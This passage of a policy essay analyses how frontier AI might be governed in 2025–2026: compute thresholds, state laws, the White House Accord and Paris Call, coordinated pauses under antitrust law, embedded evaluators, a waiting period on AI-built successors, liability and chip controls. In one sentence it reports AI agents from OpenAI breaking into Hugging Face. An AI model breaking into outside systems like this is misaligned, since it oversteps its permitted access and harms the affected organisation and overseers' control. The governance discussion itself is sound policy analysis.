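| 2025 | 10 × 10^25 FLOP | Only just | Yes |
| 2026 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2027 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Only just |
| 2028 | 0.4 × 10^25 | No | No |

A fixed compute threshold therefore corresponds to greater ability over time. By 2028, a model trained with just enough compute to fall under California's law would be as good as a 2025 model trained with 27 times as much. If models at the threshold in 2025 were already dangerous, the law would miss new models that were just as capable, while covering many that were unremarkable for their time. Distillation makes the problem worse, because a follower can skip some of the training that the threshold is supposed to measure.

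Legislators anticipated some of this. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Lowering the compute threshold would be a cruder fix, since it would cover hundreds of harmless models along with the few that pose a risk.

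### Legal duties that companies write themselves

Under SB 53, California fines large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks but lets them decide most of the content. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework describing how it assesses and reduces risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go further than the law requires.

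Two months later, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause from the voluntary document, which California may not have been able to enforce. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance document, Anthropic could have removed it, because SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Keeping two documents lets a company try out ambitious promises without risking a fine each time one turns out to be unworkable. But it also gives the company a reason to put only what it is certain to do in the enforceable one. Other developers' lawyers probably learned to promise less from OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which critics held the company to the wording of its own framework.

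This kind of law still works fairly well as the number of developers grows, because the state doesn't have to design rules for each one. It can also stop a company from quietly ignoring its own rules under competitive pressure. It does much less to stop companies from loosening their rules one after another, as long as each does so openly.

Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. Developers would then have the same duties across the country, but the laws would still not cover smaller or more efficient developers unless Congress also changed the thresholds.

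Whether states could still go further is also disputed. Amodei argues that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz agrees on frontier models, but would accept a single national rule on matters such as deepfakes and content labels. The outcome is unusually hard to predict because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*).

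### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures. An executive order in June 2026 set up a pre-release review of certain frontier models, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* notes that developers can choose whether to take part.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the accord recommends for companies training and deploying frontier models:

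- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that problems are fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the signatories were already doing several of these things. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated its goal as already achieved.

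The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November with a broader group of signatories, though published lists of them differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new signatures, which may explain the extra countries.

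Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On open-weight models, they only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing safeguards. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA said it lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The American Treasury Secretary joined the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed.

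The table compares the two pledges with the safety chapter of the EU's code, using the signatories that the Commission listed in August 2025.

| Developer | EU safety chapter | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, NVIDIA | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
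| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI are in all three, and they already had two of the highest grades for safety. The four Chinese companies, which make many of the best open-weight models, are in none of them. Zhipu signed the Seoul pledge in 2024, so Chinese developers don't refuse such agreements on principle. But they were never likely to be part of an accord that an American president arranged and called a plan for American companies to police themselves.

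### Why promises to slow down depend on rivals

Neither pledge commits anybody to slow down. Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026, after agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model without halting progress. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

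His plan has three steps: companies let outside evaluators work within the company, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The other two need other parties to agree.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines an essay in which Anthropic had already explained this condition. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wrote that stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide what should happen next. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in.

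These conditions make sense for each company but are very hard to satisfy together. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Each new developer near the frontier is another party that has to agree and that could secretly break the agreement.

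A conditional promise is useful only if somebody can check the condition. Anthropic's essay also notes that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Inspectors would need different evidence for different conditions. A huge training run needs tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so data-centre records could reveal it. A small experiment that finds a better training method leaves far fewer traces, and only somebody with access to a company's internal systems could tell whether its newest model was helping to design the next one.

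The number of inspections also grows quickly if developers inspect one another. Each of *n* developers has *n* − 1 others to check, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) inspections, or 6 for three developers and 90 for ten. A single auditor would need only ten inspections for ten developers, but all ten companies, possibly in several countries, would have to trust it with their most valuable secrets.

### Antitrust law and coordinated pauses

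Even developers that trusted one another might break American law by agreeing to pause. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harms, but treat a few kinds as illegal without considering the benefits. An agreement to limit output is the classic example, and a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors not to develop or release products.

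A safety motive might not protect companies from antitrust liability. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might take a catastrophic risk to the public more seriously, but a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and state prosecutors could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

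How great the danger is depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They investigate the problem and resume once they have dealt with it. The scheme comes in four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each:

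| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure on each developer | Low |
| Formal agreement | Promises to one another | High |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, whose tests trigger the pause | Intermediate |
| Legal duty | A law that requires tests and pauses | Largely disappears |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, would also help a prosecutor prove an illegal agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of a lawsuit could also deter companies from less drastic cooperation, such as joint safety testing or sharing information, even when it would clearly do good.

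The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and could explain when they would tolerate a safety agreement. This would remove one excuse for not cooperating, but it wouldn't give any company a reason to cooperate or affect developers that stay out. Economists have long known that an agreement to restrict output tends to collapse when outsiders can expand theirs. Only the fourth version avoids this problem, and only where the law applies.

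Outsiders may not gain as much from a pause as this suggests. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. A developer that mostly copies can't easily overtake a leading company that has paused. The effect is weaker for developers that do their own research, and nobody knows how much of Chinese developers' progress depends on copying.

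### Evaluators inside companies and shared standards

Amodei's embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He writes in his second essay that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators since September.

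An evaluator present during training avoids the short deadlines and limited access that outside testers complain about, and might notice a test environment that isn't properly sealed. But the company can end a voluntary arrangement, so the evaluator has the same reason as outside testers to stay on good terms with the company. That is one argument for Amodei's proposal to make the arrangement a legal requirement.

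The number of developers is a harder problem to solve. If each developer needs five evaluators, the twelve that had passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 would need 60 people, and fifty developers would need 250, all with skills that developers themselves pay very well for. A law could limit the requirement to companies at the frontier, whose number may stay small, but it would then miss followers whose models are dangerous without being the best.

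Shared standards are easier to extend to newcomers. For example, if the companies in the White House Accord agreed on how to test for biological weapons, any other developer could use the same test. Deutscher reports that the start-up AIUC has already published a standard for safety audits, with input from several prominent AI companies. An industry body could certify models against such standards, and hospitals or banks could then refuse to buy uncertified models. This would put pressure even on developers that had never joined, if they wanted those customers. It wouldn't affect a developer that gives its weights away to anyone.

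In 2025 Hassabis proposed something more ambitious than an industry body. He called for an international research centre for advanced AI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, along with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a council of many countries to decide how to use the results. The research centre would reduce the number of competitors by having them work together. It would also require companies now worth hundreds of billions of dollars to hand over their most valuable work, and no government has taken serious steps towards it.

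### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In his second essay, Amodei proposes a legal limit on how quickly companies can use a new model to improve the next one. The required delay would be 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic has adopted a shorter delay itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on its successors, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

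A waiting period matters more the faster AI research becomes. If building a new generation of models takes *G* days and each must then wait *w* days before helping with the next, a company can go through at most 365/(*G* + *w*) generations a year:

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
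| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

At today's pace, a 14-day wait would hardly be noticeable. If AI systems could build their successors in a week, the same wait would cut the number of generations by two thirds, and a 90-day wait would almost completely prevent a runaway process. The actual slowdown would be smaller than these numbers suggest, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

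The table also shows why Anthropic's own version is so much shorter than the one it wants in law. A company that waits alone falls *w* days further behind with each generation. If the follower's progress didn't depend on the leader's, seven generations with a 14-day wait, or two with a 60-day wait, would use up a three-month lead over the best open-weight model.

A rule like this would be very hard to enforce from outside. Researchers use models for everything from fixing small bugs to designing experiments, and someone would have to decide which uses count as improving the next model. Inspectors would then have to see how the company was using the model internally. The speed limit therefore depends on embedded evaluators or something similar, and it would not work against a developer that refused to let them in.

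### Liability

Lawsuits have an advantage over the other remedies because anyone who causes harm through carelessness can be liable, including a new company, without a list of developers or a compute threshold. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Both he and Mowshowitz think liability isn't enough by itself.

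The main weakness is that a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs *k* and reduces the chance of a disaster by Δ*p*, and the disaster would do harm worth *H*. The precaution is worthwhile for society if

Δ*p* × *H* > *k*,

but a developer with assets of *A* has a financial reason to take it only if

Δ*p* × min(*H*, *A*) > *k*.

A precaution that costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would save society $100 million on average. A company with $500 billion in assets would expect to save the same amount, so it would pay for the precaution. A company with $2 billion can't lose more than that, so it would expect to save only $2 million and wouldn't pay. If proliferation mostly adds small developers, a growing share of developers will lack the financial incentive to take such precautions. Compulsory insurance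 could help, but insurers would need to know how likely such a disaster is, and nobody knows that.

Victims would also have to show which model caused the harm and that its developer was careless. This is difficult when an attacker used an open-weight model that someone else had modified, and a lawsuit is nearly hopeless if the developer has no assets in a country whose courts would hear the case.

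### Chips and talks with China

Chip controls affect developers whether or not they have signed any commitment. Advanced chips are physical goods that come from very few suppliers. In US Senate testimony setting out Anthropic's position, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls. Anthropic isn't neutral on this issue, because it would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

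The controls are much better at limiting the largest training runs than at stopping proliferation, because a developer can train a model like Kimi K2.5 with far fewer chips than those runs need. Controls also don't make anyone more careful. They can give leading developers time, which helps safety only if those developers use it to take precautions.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the American lead comes mainly from having more compute, so moderate safety rules would not end it. A rough calculation supports this. If effective compute at the frontier grows almost 14-fold a year, the 20% overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring sets the company back by about a month. That delay matters when followers are only a few months behind, but it is too short to give China the lead.

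Critics think the controls do harm. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says many American policymakers see the competition as zero-sum and believe whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence will win. In the race models, that belief is a form of enmity, and high enmity leads both sides to take more risk. Controls that slow a rival might therefore make it less willing to agree on safety.

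None of the Western pledges cover Chinese developers, and of the remedies, only an agreement between the US and Chinese governments could close this gap. Amodei wants the United States to seek one while keeping its chip controls. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But at the start of October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). By November, he and Xi Jinping were discussing joint guardrails but had not published any terms.

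A hotline is a sensible place to start because it works even between governments that distrust each other. Limits on training would require each side to let the other verify what happens in its data centres. Both governments would also have to enforce the limits on their own companies, and the American government has so far been unwilling to impose such limits even for its own reasons.

### Would the rules protect the leaders?

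Many people in the industry think rules like these would mainly protect the companies proposing them. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, argues that such rules would entrench incumbents. Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. Amodei acknowledges in his first essay that people accuse the company of regulatory capture.

One part of the objection is that many compliance costs are fixed. If audits, reports and lawyers cost $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. Another part is that the leading companies have the staff to attend every meeting where standards are written, and will favour tests they already run. The six companies in the White House Accord agreed to set standards together, and neither Cohere nor Mistral is among them.

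Leading developers have begun to ask for a slower pace while cheaper open-weight models are taking customers from them. A slowdown that applied to everyone would preserve their lead and give them longer to profit from their existing models. Under antitrust law, this is the expected effect of an agreement among competitors to restrict output. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period, Parekh reports. The rise could have had many causes, but investors evidently didn't think the plan would cost the company much.

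Some of the remedies also hurt particular rivals most. Chip controls hurt Chinese developers, and developers who publish weights can't follow rules built around account monitoring. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, which sells chips to all sides, has disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open models, according to Parekh. Huang and Gomez have commercial interests here too.

Supporters reply that the strictest duties apply only to the largest developers. California's revenue threshold exempts most start-ups, and the EU's code has simpler ways for small companies to comply. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier. His proposed waiting period would also constrain the leaders first, because only their models can do useful AI research. If followers could continue at their current pace, the waiting period would shrink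 the leaders' advantage. It would entrench the leaders only if it stopped others from reaching a level the leaders had already passed.

Someone who gains from a rule can still be right about the danger it addresses. A possible conflict of interest is a reason to check who writes and enforces the rule. Felstead wants to make safety agreements easier but opposes giving AI companies a general exemption from antitrust law, and would attach conditions that stop them from using safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. The conflict-of-interest objection is therefore strongest against standards that the leading companies write among themselves, and much weaker against a duty to report incidents to a public authority.

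However, the exemptions that answer the objection also widen the coverage gap. A company with $50 million in revenue can publish a model that helps people attack computer networks, and those attacks are no less harmful because the company is small. Scaling duties to a model's abilities would address this better than scaling them to the developer's size. Every developer above a low compute threshold could submit its model for a short, standard test. A government institute could run the test at public expense to avoid burdening newcomers. Only models that showed dangerous abilities would need long evaluations and stronger safeguards, whoever built them.

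That approach has its own difficulties. Short tests miss things, and developers would have to submit open-weight models before publishing them, since nobody can recall the copies. A small developer with a very capable model would also face the same costs as Google, so the approach would still somewhat entrench incumbents at the frontier.
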